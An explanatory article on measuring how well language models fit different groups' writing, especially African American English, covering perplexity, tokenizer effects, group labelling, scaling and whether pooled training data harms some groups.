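# How training one language model on everyone's text can serve some demographic groups worse

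## How a language model's fit to a group's writing is measured

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Chatbots use these probabilities to write, and phone keyboards use them to suggest words. Developers usually train one model on text pooled from many people, who differ in age, region, religion, ethnicity and dialect. The resulting model predicts some groups' writing better than others'. Adding text from other people often improves the model for everyone, but in some experiments it has made the model worse for a group whose writing was already in the pool. Researchers have tried to correct this by giving some groups' text more weight in training, giving the model information about the writer, or training it further on one group's text.

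Much of the research concerns two varieties of English. African American English (AAE), sometimes called African American Vernacular English or African American Language, has its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Standard American English (SAE) is the variety used in schools, newspapers and most edited prose. Some African Americans don't speak AAE, and some people of other backgrounds do.

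### Log loss and perplexity

A language model predicts text in units called tokens. Before the model runs, a program called the tokeniser splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and cutting rarer strings into pieces. During training, the model processes a passage one token at a time, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability.

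The usual measure of error is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, expressed in nats. If the three tokens of a short message had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, their losses would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30 nats, with a mean of 1.46. Perplexity is the exponential of that mean, here 4.3, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures indicate a better fit.

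Average-loss training, also known as maximum likelihood or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the mean loss over all the training text. When several groups wrote that text, the mean weights each group's loss by its share of the tokens. If a change to the model lowers the loss by 0.02 nats per token on 90% of the text and raises it by 0.10 nats per token on the other 10%, the average falls by 0.008 nats, so training favours the change. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, describe the aim of such training as closely matching the distribution of the training mixture as a whole, which is a different aim from closely matching each of its parts.

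### Why a higher perplexity is weak evidence of worse service

To see how well a model fits one group, researchers compute its loss on text by that group which they kept out of training. That loss has two components. Write p_g for the true distribution of the group's text and q for the model's distribution. For any passage x,

−ln q(x) = −ln p_g(x) + ln [p_g(x) / q(x)]

and averaging over the group's writing gives

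loss of q on group g = H(p_g) + KL(p_g || q).

H(p_g) is the entropy of the group's writing, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. KL(p_g || q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model's shortfall, the extra loss it has because its probabilities differ from the true ones. The shortfall is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

A model can have higher perplexity on one group's writing yet fit another group's worse. In a simple example, writers in group A always choose between two equally likely words, and writers in group B choose among four. The entropies are ln 2 and ln 4, or 0.69 and 1.39 nats. In B's contexts the model gives each of the four words its true probability of 0.25. In A's contexts it gives each of the two words only 0.3 and puts the remaining 0.4 on words that A never uses. The perplexity is 4.0 for B and 3.3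 for A, but no model could do better for B, while a better one would lower A's loss by 0.51 nats per word.

*Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) found that models predicted heavily inflected languages less well. The paper suggested that either such text carries more unpredictable information or the models failed to learn its patterns, and left the choice between these explanations to later work. Dialects raise a similar problem. African American English (AAE) has no fixed spelling in casual writing, and a writer who can choose among several spellings is harder to predict, however good the model.

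Oren and colleagues ran into this problem when training a model to do well on its worst topic. With raw log loss, the training procedure focused almost entirely on topics that are inherently hard to predict, such as long news stories. They therefore subtracted an estimate of each topic's entropy from the loss. Entropy can't be observed directly, so they estimated it with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. A crude estimate is good enough for this purpose if it is wrong by about the same amount for every topic, but it would not be adequate for measuring the absolute size of one group's shortfall.

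### Three comparisons that answer different questions

The most common design measures one pooled model's loss on the writing of two groups. For instance, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested nine open models on the same reasoning problems in AAE and SAE, and found that loss was 0.56 nats per token higher on the AAE versions. A gap like this combines a difference in entropy with a difference in shortfall. It also doesn't show the effect of pooling, because the group with the higher loss might do even worse under a model trained only on its own text.

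To learn whether pooling hurts a group, one compares the pooled model with a group-only model, trained only on that group's text, and scores both on the same held-out text from the group. The entropy is the same for both models, so any difference in loss is a difference in shortfall. If the pooled model does worse, the other groups' text did harm on balance. The pooled model's shortfall is then at least the difference in loss, because no model's loss can fall below the entropy. Oren and colleagues report an example in which the groups are kinds of text rather than kinds of people. A model trained on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses had a perplexity of 32 on such reviews, while a model trained on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% newswire had a perplexity of 43. The difference in log loss is 0.30 nats, so the second model's shortfall on reviews is at least that large.

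This test isolates the effect of adding other people's text only if the group's own data stay the same. If the training budget is fixed and other people's text replaces some of the group's, the pooled model could score worse just because it was trained on less of the group's text.

Another design trains the model on everyone's text but also gives it information about the writer. *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* (Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2020) did this with Reddit users' age, gender, location and religion. If the informed model predicts a group's writing better than the ordinary pooled model does, some of the ordinary model's loss on that writing was avoidable, but this does not show that pooling harmed the group.

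In a hypothetical example, a pooled model has a loss of 3.4 nats on group A and 3.0 on group B. On A, a model trained only on that group's writing has a loss of 3.6, and a pooled model given group information has a loss of 3.3. The between-group gap is 0.4 nats against A, but pooling lowered A's loss by 0.2 nats compared with the group-only model. Another 0.1 nats was avoidable by adding group information. Someone who saw only the 0.4 gap might conclude that A needs a separate model, but that model would serve A worse.

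Using a pooled model on one group is a case of what machine learning researchers call subpopulation shift. In *WILDS*, a collection of test datasets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) define this as training a model on a mixture of domains, such as demographic groups or regions, and then using it only on domains from that mixture, in different proportions. For example, a group that wrote 5% of the training text writes 100% of the text the model is used on if its members are the only users. Koh and colleagues distinguish this from domain generalisation, where the model is used on domains that were absent from training. The distinction is less clear when a group is present in the training data but extremely rare. Under subpopulation shift, they usually judge a model by its performance on its worst domain, since average performance can be good even when the model does badly on one group.

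### Making the scores comparable

Perplexity depends on the tokeniser as well as on the model. Suppose a model gives a sentence a total loss of 30 nats. If the tokeniser splits the sentence into 10 tokens, the mean loss per token is 3 nats and the perplexity is about 20, but if it splits the sentence into 15 tokens, the mean loss is 2 nats and the perplexity is about 7.4, even though the probability of the sentence is the same.

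In *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures model fit on 585 kinds of text, Magnusson and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to use one fixed vocabulary of tokens wherever they can. Where they cannot, the benchmark compares models by bits per byte, which is the total loss, converted from nats to bits, divided by the number of bytes in the text. The byte count does not depend on the tokeniser. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) repeats *Paloma*'s caution that dividing by bytes only partly corrects for differences in vocabulary.

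Per-token losses are comparable when a pooled model and a group-only model share a tokeniser and score the same text. They are slightly less comparable between groups, because tokenisers cut unfamiliar spellings into more pieces. Yang compared AAE tweets with SAE rewrites of them and found that the AAE versions took 0.07 more tokens per word on average, which spreads the loss over more tokens and makes AAE look slightly easier to predict than it was. Measuring loss per byte can make AAE look harder to predict instead. The AAE spelling "talmbout" has 8 characters and "talking about" has 13. If a model's total loss is 13 bits on each, the standard form scores 1.0 bits per byte and the AAE form 1.6.

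Comparing a model's total loss on two texts with the same meaning, without dividing by the number of tokens or bytes, avoids both problems. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested this on 50 small models covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. Perplexity closely followed the number of tokens (a rank correlation of −0.93), and bits per byte followed the number of bytes (−0.94), so both scores largely reflected how long the text was in the chosen unit. Total loss on matched sentences had no significant correlation with any measure of length.

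Comparing texts that have the same meaning also removes differences in what groups write about. A model trained on little text about a sport will do badly on its followers' writing, whatever their dialect. The topic should be held fixed when testing whether a model handles a dialect, but not when measuring how well it serves the people who use it, since they write about their own topics.

Parallel texts in AAE and SAE are scarce, and each set has faults. Yang's loss figures come from a set that Lin, Mao and colleagues built for *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024). They hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. The annotators checked one another's versions for naturalness, and people who do not speak AAE checked that the content was unchanged. The pairs were carefully made, but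 few people write logic puzzles in AAE, so they do not closely resemble everyday writing. The SAE originals come from well-known public benchmarks, which may appear in training data. Magnusson and colleagues insist on removing test material from training data because models score better on documents that were wholly or partly included in it. Any model trained on the originals would show a gap for that reason too. Yang reworded some of the items, which may have reduced the effect.

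Rewriting a text can itself affect its score. Cotterell and colleagues warn that translated text tends to be simpler than original text. In Lin and colleagues' set, the AAE half is the rewritten one, so this bias would shrink the gap between the halves. The wording also depends on who rewrites the text. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) found that different Bible translations into one language gave somewhat different scores, though style accounted for less than half of the variance.

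The tokeniser explains at most part of the difference between AAE and SAE. Yang gave nine models the text one character at a time, and their uncertainty about the next token was still higher on the AAE version in 93% of pairs. Entropy remains a possible explanation, because two texts with the same meaning can differ in how predictable their wording is.

### Deciding which group a writer belongs to

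All of these measurements need text from a known group, and most text isn't labeled that way. The most direct way to get labels is to ask the writers. In *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) paid survey participants for their demographic details and Twitter account names. The resulting labels are about as accurate as such labels can be, but the sample was small, with 374 African American users and 3,182 white users. It included only people willing to share an account name, and the analysis left out multiracial participants because there were too few.

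A cheaper way to label users by ethnicity is to search for statements they make about themselves. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, searched Twitter profiles for words such as "black", "Asian" and "Latina" and found 2.67 million matching users. Many matches were unrelated to the user's ethnicity, since "black" and "white" are also colours. After a first screening, 76.7% of the labels were correct, and filters for colour words, plurals, stock phrases and quotations raised this to 86.8%. People who state their ethnicity in a profile may also write differently from those who do not, and better filters cannot remove this selection effect.

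Much of the work on AAE uses labels inferred from neighbourhood demographics. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) started with 59.2 million geotagged tweets sent by 2.8 million US users in 2013. The researchers matched each tweet to its census block group, an area of about 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the local shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents over each user's tweets. They then used a statistical model to learn a separate word distribution for each of the four categories. The model's initial estimate was that a user's words resembled the mix of the neighbourhood, but the words could change that estimate, so a tweet from a mostly Black area could still count as white-aligned. The researchers kept users with an estimated share of at least 80% for one category and less than 5% for Hispanic and Asian language combined,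 which left 830,000 AAE-aligned tweets and 7.3 million white-aligned ones. *Paloma* is one of the benchmarks that use tweets from this collection to compare the two.

The AAE-aligned tweets contain AAE. Of 31 spellings that linguists had linked to AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as likely under the model's African American category as outside it. Three well-known grammatical constructions, such as the habitual "be" in "I be tripping", were about 9 to 14 times as frequent as in the white-aligned tweets. But the label describes a way of writing in certain places, not how the writers identify themselves. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) "hesitate to call these 'AAE' and 'SAE' corpora". Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar add that census figures go out of date, that people who share their location are unusual even among Twitter users, and that people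 tweet away from home. They also trained a classifier on the tweets and tested it on their survey participants. Given one African American user and one other user at random, it ranked the African American user higher about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 80% threshold favours users whose vocabulary is most distinctive, so the gap in loss measured on these tweets probably overstates the gap for African American writers in general. Message length also differs, and this affects loss. Blodgett and O'Connor found that 41.7% of AAE-aligned messages had five tokens or fewer, which gives a model little context.

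The labelling model is also unreliable on text from outside Twitter. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied it to C4, a large collection of web pages used for training, and asked three native speakers of AAE to judge the results. They found features of AAE in 44.7% of the texts that the model had scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 23.0% of those scored above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

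## Whose writing language models predict less well

Almost every published measurement compares how well a single model, trained on everyone's text, predicts each group's writing. Even on parallel texts, gaps between groups can reflect differences in how inherently unpredictable the writing is (its entropy), as well as how far the model falls short of the best possible prediction. The gaps also don't show whether training on the pooled text harmed any group.

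### African American English in recent models

In the most recent measurement, Yang tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 1,200 pairs of reasoning problems. These were base models, which have been trained on raw text but not yet turned into chatbots, and they had between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Every model had a higher mean loss on the AAE versions. The gap averaged 0.56 nats per token and ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 across the models.

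A difference in log loss is the logarithm of a ratio of perplexities, so a difference of 0.56 means that perplexity was about 75% higher on the AAE versions (e^0.56 ≈ 1.75). Across models, the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 1.9. A few awkward rewrites can't explain this gap, because in a larger set of models that included chatbots, the AAE version had the higher perplexity in 96% of pairs on average.

The gap was wider on tweets. Yang scored AAE tweets and their SAE rewrites, and the median perplexity ratio was 2.89, compared with 1.65 for the reasoning problems. Some of the difference may come from the simpler wording of rewritten text, which would shrink the gap on the reasoning problems but widen it on the tweets, where the SAE versions are the rewrites. Tweets also contain more informal spelling than logic puzzles, so the two varieties probably differ more in tweets.

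Higher loss on a question matters to users mainly if the answer gets worse. Yang gave eight chat models the same problems in SAE and AAE, asking them to reason step by step in one test and to answer immediately in another. Accuracy was lower on AAE in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in SAE and 88.0% in AAE when it reasoned step by step, and 63.3% and 59.6% when it answered immediately. The table shows the step-by-step results, and its last column shows the number of AAE errors per SAE error.

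| Model | SAE accuracy (%) | AAE accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | AAE errors per SAE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 1.34 |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 1.57 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 1.17 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 1.13 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 | 1.12 |

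These are averages over four kinds of task, and scores on a few individual tasks were higher in AAE than in SAE. Qwen 8B, for instance, solved 74.7% of the planning problems in AAE and 68.9% in SAE.

The higher loss does not fully explain the lower accuracy. As a control, Yang garbled the SAE problems in several ways and translated them into other languages. Deleting 15% of the characters at random raised perplexity more than AAE did (a ratio of 2.06 against 1.65). But no garbled or translated version lowered accuracy by more than 1.23 points, while AAE lowered it by 3.09 in the same test. One possible reason is that a model can misread an AAE construction as an SAE one with a different meaning, whereas it can usually still work out the meaning when a letter is missing. Memorisation could also contribute, because a garbled problem resembles the public benchmark question it came from more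 closely than a reworded one does.

Earlier work offers some support for the idea of misreading. For *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) collected African American English (AAE) from tweets, Reddit, interviews, focus groups and hip-hop lyrics. AAE speakers rewrote these texts in mainstream English, giving 346 pairs. The researchers then hid a phrase in each text and measured how well three models (GPT-3, BART and T5) predicted it. The hidden phrases were generally harder to predict in AAE, especially when they were verb phrases. AAE verbs can mark distinctions that mainstream English verbs do not.

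The same researchers asked models, including GPT-4, to translate between the two varieties. The models usually handled "ain't", double negatives and the habitual "be", but they had trouble with forms that look like SAE and mean something else. No model correctly interpreted "It used to be broken controllers", which means there used to be broken controllers.

### Other varieties of English

Parallel texts for most other varieties are even scarcer than for AAE, so researchers often generate them with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies a dialect's grammatical rules to SAE sentences. Its AAE rules, for example, turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". Yang compared SAE text with versions that the program had converted into five varieties. The median perplexity ratios were 4.92 for Singaporean English, 3.99 for Indian English, 3.13 for AAE, 2.10 for Appalachian English and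 1.46 for Chicano English.

These ratios probably overstate the gaps for real writers. The ratio for machine-converted AAE is almost twice the 1.65 that Yang found on problems rewritten by AAE speakers, though the source texts also differ. To make the test harder, the program uses uncommon rules more often than speakers do. Text with an unnatural density of dialect features would have a high loss even under a model that predicted the dialect well. The ratios also depend on the number of tokens, which was lower in the Singaporean and Indian versions than in the SAE originals. If a rule drops a short, predictable word such as "the", the mean loss per token can rise even when the total loss on the sentence does not.

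*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used the same program to test the accuracy of Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on multiple-choice questions. On BoolQ, a set of questions that people typed into Google, accuracy fell by 3.1 to 5.6 points in Singaporean English, 2.3 to 4.2 in Indian English and 1.9 to 3.6 in AAE. Singaporean English also had the largest rise in perplexity, as it did in Yang's results.

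The paper's most striking figure, a loss of accuracy of up to about 20%, is harder to interpret because it covers only the questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE. The SAE score on those questions is 100% by definition, so rewording can only lower it, even if the rewording corrects as many answers as it spoils across the whole test. The smaller BoolQ figures avoid this problem, but each dialect score covers only the questions that the program changed, while the SAE score covers all of them. This makes little difference for Singaporean and Indian English, where the program changed nearly every question, but it changed only 39% of the BoolQ questions for Chicano English. On MMLU, a test of general and specialist knowledge, the mismatch makes GPT-4o-mini look worst on Chicano English, with a drop of 6.1 points. But when Pan and colleagues compared answers to the same questions,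 Chicano English had the smallest drop of the six varieties.

Some rules had large effects on their own. Using the existential "it", leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun phrase, and using "y'all" each produced at least 45% of the drop that came from applying all of a dialect's rules, among questions where the rule applied and the model had been right in SAE. No model interpreted the existential "it" correctly in the earlier translation test.

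How well language models predict naturally occurring text also varies widely around the world. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, collected English-language tweets sent from within 25 kilometres of 927 airports. To limit differences in topic, they grouped the tweets into collections, each with one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "money" and "family". They scored 86,186 of these collections, from 130 countries, with six models from the OPT and BLOOM families. They report each result in standard deviations above or below the worldwide mean.

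Under the largest OPT model, perplexity on tweets from the United States was 1.17 standard deviations below the mean, and on tweets from the United Kingdom it was 0.84 below. It was 0.22 above the mean for Nigeria, 1.01 for the Philippines, 1.06 for India and 1.38 for Malaysia. The largest BLOOM model showed a similar pattern. Cities within India differed from one another far more than cities within the United Kingdom did. Neither a country's population nor its income per head predicted how well the models fitted its tweets, and the volume of air travel did not predict the fit for individual places.

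Dunn and colleagues point out that perplexity on these tweets reflects knowledge of local people and places as well as local English. The figures are therefore a poor measure of dialect alone. Automatic language filters may also have let through tweets that mix English with another language, which would raise perplexity in multilingual countries for reasons unrelated to the local English.

### Non-native writers

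Language models sometimes predict non-native writing better than native writing. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured the loss of a small Llama model on 450 Czech essays by non-native students and 450 by native schoolchildren. The non-native essays were harder to predict, with a mean loss of 3.48 nats per token compared with 3.19 for the native essays. The result was reversed on two sets of English essays from an earlier study. The same model's loss was 2.50 on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for an English test and 2.99 on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

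The researchers attribute the reversal to two features of learners' writing. A limited vocabulary makes the next word easier to guess, while grammatical errors make it harder. Errors had the larger effect in Czech, which has many more word endings to get wrong. A model can therefore have a low loss on learners' English because learners choose common words, even if it handles their errors badly. The groups in the English comparison also had different essay tasks and were probably different ages, so native language is not the only difference between them.

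### Age, race, education and social class

Asking many people to complete the same sentence removes differences in topic. *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used data from 307 people who had supplied the last word of sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___". Participants reported their own age, gender, race and education. The researchers split each attribute in two, which made 16 groups. For each of 17 models, they counted how often the model's top guess was among a group's most common answers.

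The best-served and worst-served groups differed by 3.6 to 10.0 percentage points, depending on the model. The models matched the answers of young non-white men least well and also did poorly for older white participants. However, only 47 participants were non-white, and five of the 16 groups had four members or fewer. A group that small gives a short and erratic list of common answers, which could lower its score under any model.

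The test also gave the models no information about who was completing the sentence. Each model therefore made the same predictions for everyone, and where the groups preferred different words, those predictions were wrong for some of them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives the model such information by opening a passage in AAE, then compares the model's perplexity on AAE and SAE continuations.

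Social class is harder to study because few collections of text record it and the information is sensitive. In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) used 95,000 lines of dialogue from 19 films and television shows instead. They labelled each title by the class and race of its main characters, then scored the lines with three models of 7 billion parameters each. The mean perplexities for American shows were as follows.

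| Main characters | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Lower class | 329 | 275 |
| Lower to middle class | – | 343 |
| Middle class | – | 229 |
| Middle to upper class | 260 | 206 |
| Upper class | – | 302 |

Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that lower status leads to higher perplexity. The figures only partly fit that conclusion, because dialogue from upper-class white shows was harder to predict than dialogue from lower-class white ones. *Arrested Development* is the only upper-class American show, and *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* the only middle-to-upper-class Black one, so a difference between classes may be a difference between two teams of scriptwriters. A few very surprising lines could also change the means a lot. Mistral's perplexity on lower-class dialogue, for example, had a mean of 295 and a standard deviation of 690.

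Real users' writing varies with class. *The AI Gap* (2025) analysed 6,482 prompts sent to language models and found that upper-class participants wrote shorter prompts with slightly more abstract words. The effect of such differences on loss is not obvious. For example, a shorter prompt gives the model less context, which would tend to raise the loss per token for upper-class writers.

### Whether larger models close the gap

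*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher model, tested whether these gaps shrink as models grow. It compared models ranging from 44 million to 280 billion parameters on the AAE-aligned and white-aligned tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had selected, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) later adopted as a test of dialect fairness. Perplexity was higher on the AAE-aligned tweets at every size. As the models grew, it fell at roughly the same rate for both sets of tweets, and the report concluded that the gap does not close with scale.

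The report expressed this rate as a relative decrease from the smallest model's perplexity, and other measures would lead to other conclusions. Suppose a small model has a loss of 4.00 nats on SAE and 4.56 on AAE, and a large model has a loss of 2.00 on SAE and 2.56 on AAE.

| Measure of the gap | Small model | Large model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in log loss | 0.56 | 0.56 | unchanged |
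| Ratio of perplexities | 1.75 | 1.75 | unchanged |
| Difference in perplexity | 41.0 | 5.5 | narrower |
| Ratio of log losses | 1.14 | 1.28 | wider |

The difference in log loss is the most informative of these, because it separates entropy from the model's shortfall. For groups A and B,

loss gap = [H(p_A) − H(p_B)] + [KL(p_A || q) − KL(p_B || q)]

The first bracket depends only on the writing, so it stays the same when a larger model replaces a smaller one. Any change in the gap must come from the second bracket, the difference between the two shortfalls. This holds even for non-parallel texts, such as the tweets in the Gopher test, as long as every model is tested on the same texts and uses the same tokeniser.

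A constant gap therefore means that increasing model size has reduced both shortfalls by the same number of nats, whether or not they were equal to begin with. If they were equal, the gap is entirely a difference in entropy, and no larger model will remove it. If the AAE shortfall was larger, it is still larger by the same amount, and the ratio between the two has grown. For example, if shortfalls of 1.5 and 1.0 nats both fall by 0.5, the larger goes from 1.5 times the smaller to twice the smaller. The Gopher results are compatible with either possibility.

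Yang's measurements, like Gopher's, show that the gap persists in larger models. It was between 0.47 and 0.66 nats in all nine models, which ranged from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. These measurements are weaker evidence about the effect of scale, because the models come from three families with different training data and tokenisers.

Dunn and colleagues also found that model size made little difference to which places have high perplexity. Scores for different sizes of OPT had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. But these scores cannot show whether the gaps between places shrink in larger models, because the researchers standardised them separately for each model, which gives every model the same overall spread. The scores would look the same even if all the gaps had halved.

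Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was smaller in the larger models of some families and larger in those of others. From the smallest to the largest model, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 3.6 in GPT-2 and from 10.0 to 9.0 in ELECTRA. It rose from 4.6 to 6.5 in ALBERT and from 4.9 to 6.7 in RoBERTa, and it was also wider in the larger BERT models. The narrowing in GPT-2 and ELECTRA disappears if one instead divides the worst-served group's rate of wrong guesses by the best-served group's. That ratio stayed at 1.08 in GPT-2 and rose from 1.17 to 1.20 in ELECTRA. The groups were small, so changes of one or two points could also be due to chance. The largest model had only 1.6 billion parameters.

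The same ambiguity affects the newer accuracy results. When the models reasoned step by step, the larger model had the smaller gap in percentage points in the Llama, Gemma and GPT-5.5 families, and the larger gap in the Qwen family. But in relative terms, the larger Llama model had the larger gap. Llama 70B made 17% more errors in AAE than in SAE, and Llama 8B made 13% more. The two GPT-5.5 models made 35% and 34% more. Gemma was the only family in which the larger model had the smaller gap on both measures.

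The difference in error rate between African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE), in percentage points, is the expected number of extra wrong answers per hundred questions asked in AAE. This difference is smaller with Llama 70B than with Llama 8B. The ratio of the two error rates measures how evenly the two groups share in the improvement. From Llama 8B to Llama 70B, the error rate fell by 40% in SAE and by 38% in AAE.

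## When adding other people's text makes a model worse for a group

Few researchers have directly tested whether pooling text harms a group, which requires comparing a language model trained on everyone's text with one trained only on that group's text. The best-known attempt used kinds of text instead of groups of people.

### Restaurant reviews mixed with newswire

Oren and colleagues trained separate models on the same 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews mixed with increasing amounts of newswire, then tested each model only on other Yelp sentences. Perplexity rose from 32 to 43 with the most diluted mixture, in which 4.5 million newswire sentences reduced the reviews to 10% of the text. When reviews made up 70% of the mixture, the model predicted them slightly better than a model trained on reviews alone. Large losses appeared only when the share of reviews fell below about 40%.

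Reviews and newswire differ in topic, purpose and style, probably by more than the writing of two demographic groups on the same website does.

The experiment also has a confound, because every model trained on 15 million sentences (30,000 steps of 500 sentences each), however large its mixture was. The more newswire a mixture contained, the less often the model trained on each review.

| Reviews' share of the mixture | Newswire sentences added | Passes over each review sentence | Perplexity on reviews |
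|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 32 |
| 70% | 214,000 | 21 | slightly lower |
| 40% | 750,000 | 12 | rises steeply below this share |
| 10% | 4,500,000 | 3 | 43 |

(Oren and colleagues give 100 passes for the model trained on reviews alone, but their batch size and step count imply 30. The ratio between the mixtures is the same either way.)

When reviews made up 10% of the training text, the model trained on each review about a tenth as often as the reviews-only model did. It may have done worse because the newswire interfered with what it learned about reviews, or just because it trained on them too little. Oren and colleagues also chose the learning rate and number of steps that worked best for the reviews-only model, which gave it a further advantage.

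In one control, they measured perplexity on a separate set of Yelp sentences during training and kept the version of the model that scored best, a technique called early stopping. This hardly helped, so it is unlikely that the pooled model had predicted reviews well at some earlier point and then got worse, for example by overfitting. But early stopping can only shorten training, so it can't show whether the model needed more training. To test that, they would have had to train on the 10% mixture for about ten times as many steps.

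Their remedy, a training method called topic CVaR, gives more weight to badly predicted topics. Its success doesn't settle the matter either, because giving a sentence more weight has much the same effect as training on it more often.

When the number of training steps is fixed, using 90% of them on newswire produces a worse model of reviews than using all of them on reviews. This matters in practice because real developers face such limits. But the experiment does not show that newswire harms a model that has trained on the reviews just as much. The small gain when reviews made up 70% of the training is easier to interpret, because it appeared even though the model made 30% fewer passes over the reviews.

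### Keeping the group's own training the same

Experiments on multilingual models have since supplied the missing control, with languages as the groups. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the amount of English in two ways. In one set of runs, they held the total at 100 billion tokens, so English replaced text in the other languages. The average loss on those languages held steady until English reached about 40% of the mixture, then rose. In the other set, they kept the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English to it. The average loss on the other languages barely changed, even when English made up 60% of the mixture. The results were similar for models with 3 billion parameters.

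So in these models, most of the apparent harm from English came from having less text in the other languages. The same could be true of the Yelp result, but the comparison is incomplete because the runs that kept the amount of non-English text fixed never took its share below 40%, which is about where the large losses on reviews began. An average over 29 languages could also hide a loss for one of them.

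*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* covers much smaller shares. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 8,400 small multilingual models, each for one of 252 target languages. Each model had the same tokeniser and target-language training as a model of that language alone, plus text from ten other languages. The researchers expressed the effect of the added text as the amount of target-language text that would have made the same difference.

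Chang and colleagues added a billion tokens of text in similar languages to the training data of small language models. Models with only one million tokens of the target language then did about as well on it as if they had 22% more of that text, but models with a billion tokens did about as well as if they had lost 63% of them. The amount of training on the target language didn't change, so adding other text can do harm by itself, at least in small models. The largest model had 45 million parameters, and the researchers attribute the harm to this limited capacity.

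The results also suggest that a small share of the training text is not harmful in itself. The languages with the least text made up about 0.1% of their mixtures, and they still did better with the added text. The languages that did worse already had plenty of text of their own, so the model had less to learn from text in other languages.

In a larger study, *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) found interference in bigger models too. They compared models trained on one language with models trained on equal amounts of two. They recorded the one-language model's loss after 42 billion tokens, then counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss in that language. The transfer score was zero if the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, because both models had then used 42 billion tokens of the target language. The score was negative if it needed more.

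At 2 billion parameters, the average score was negative, both for pairs of languages that share a writing system (−0.23) and for pairs that don't (−0.39). For some closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian, training on both did improve results for each. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the other scores from related measurements, so the averages are approximate. In separate runs, the penalty for adding languages was smaller in larger models.

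These studies differ on how common interference is, but all find that it depends on more than a group's share of the text. The type of text added also matters. In another experiment by Foroutan and colleagues, English stayed at 40 billion of 100 billion tokens while the number of other languages rose from 25 to 400. When each language appeared in proportion to the text available, the loss on English was 2.678 nats with both 25 and 400 other languages. When the researchers sampled rare languages more heavily, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and they attribute this rise to lower-quality text.

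Dialects of one language share most of their words and grammar, so training on one dialect might help a model with another more than training on a separate language would, but none of these experiments tests this.

### Adding reviews and comments to text classifiers

Other researchers have studied the same question with classifiers, which choose between a few labels instead of predicting the next word. Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Striving for data-model efficiency*, introduced the term "negative data externality" for cases in which adding randomly sampled data from some source raises the expected loss for a group. They measure its size as

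Δ_g = R_g(all the data) − min R_g(part of the data)

where R_g is the expected loss on group g and the minimum covers every way of keeping only some of the data from each source. If Δ_g is above zero, a developer could improve the results for g without collecting anything new, by training a second model on the best part of the data and using it only for that group. The other groups would keep the original model and lose nothing. This works only if the developer knows which group each user belongs to.

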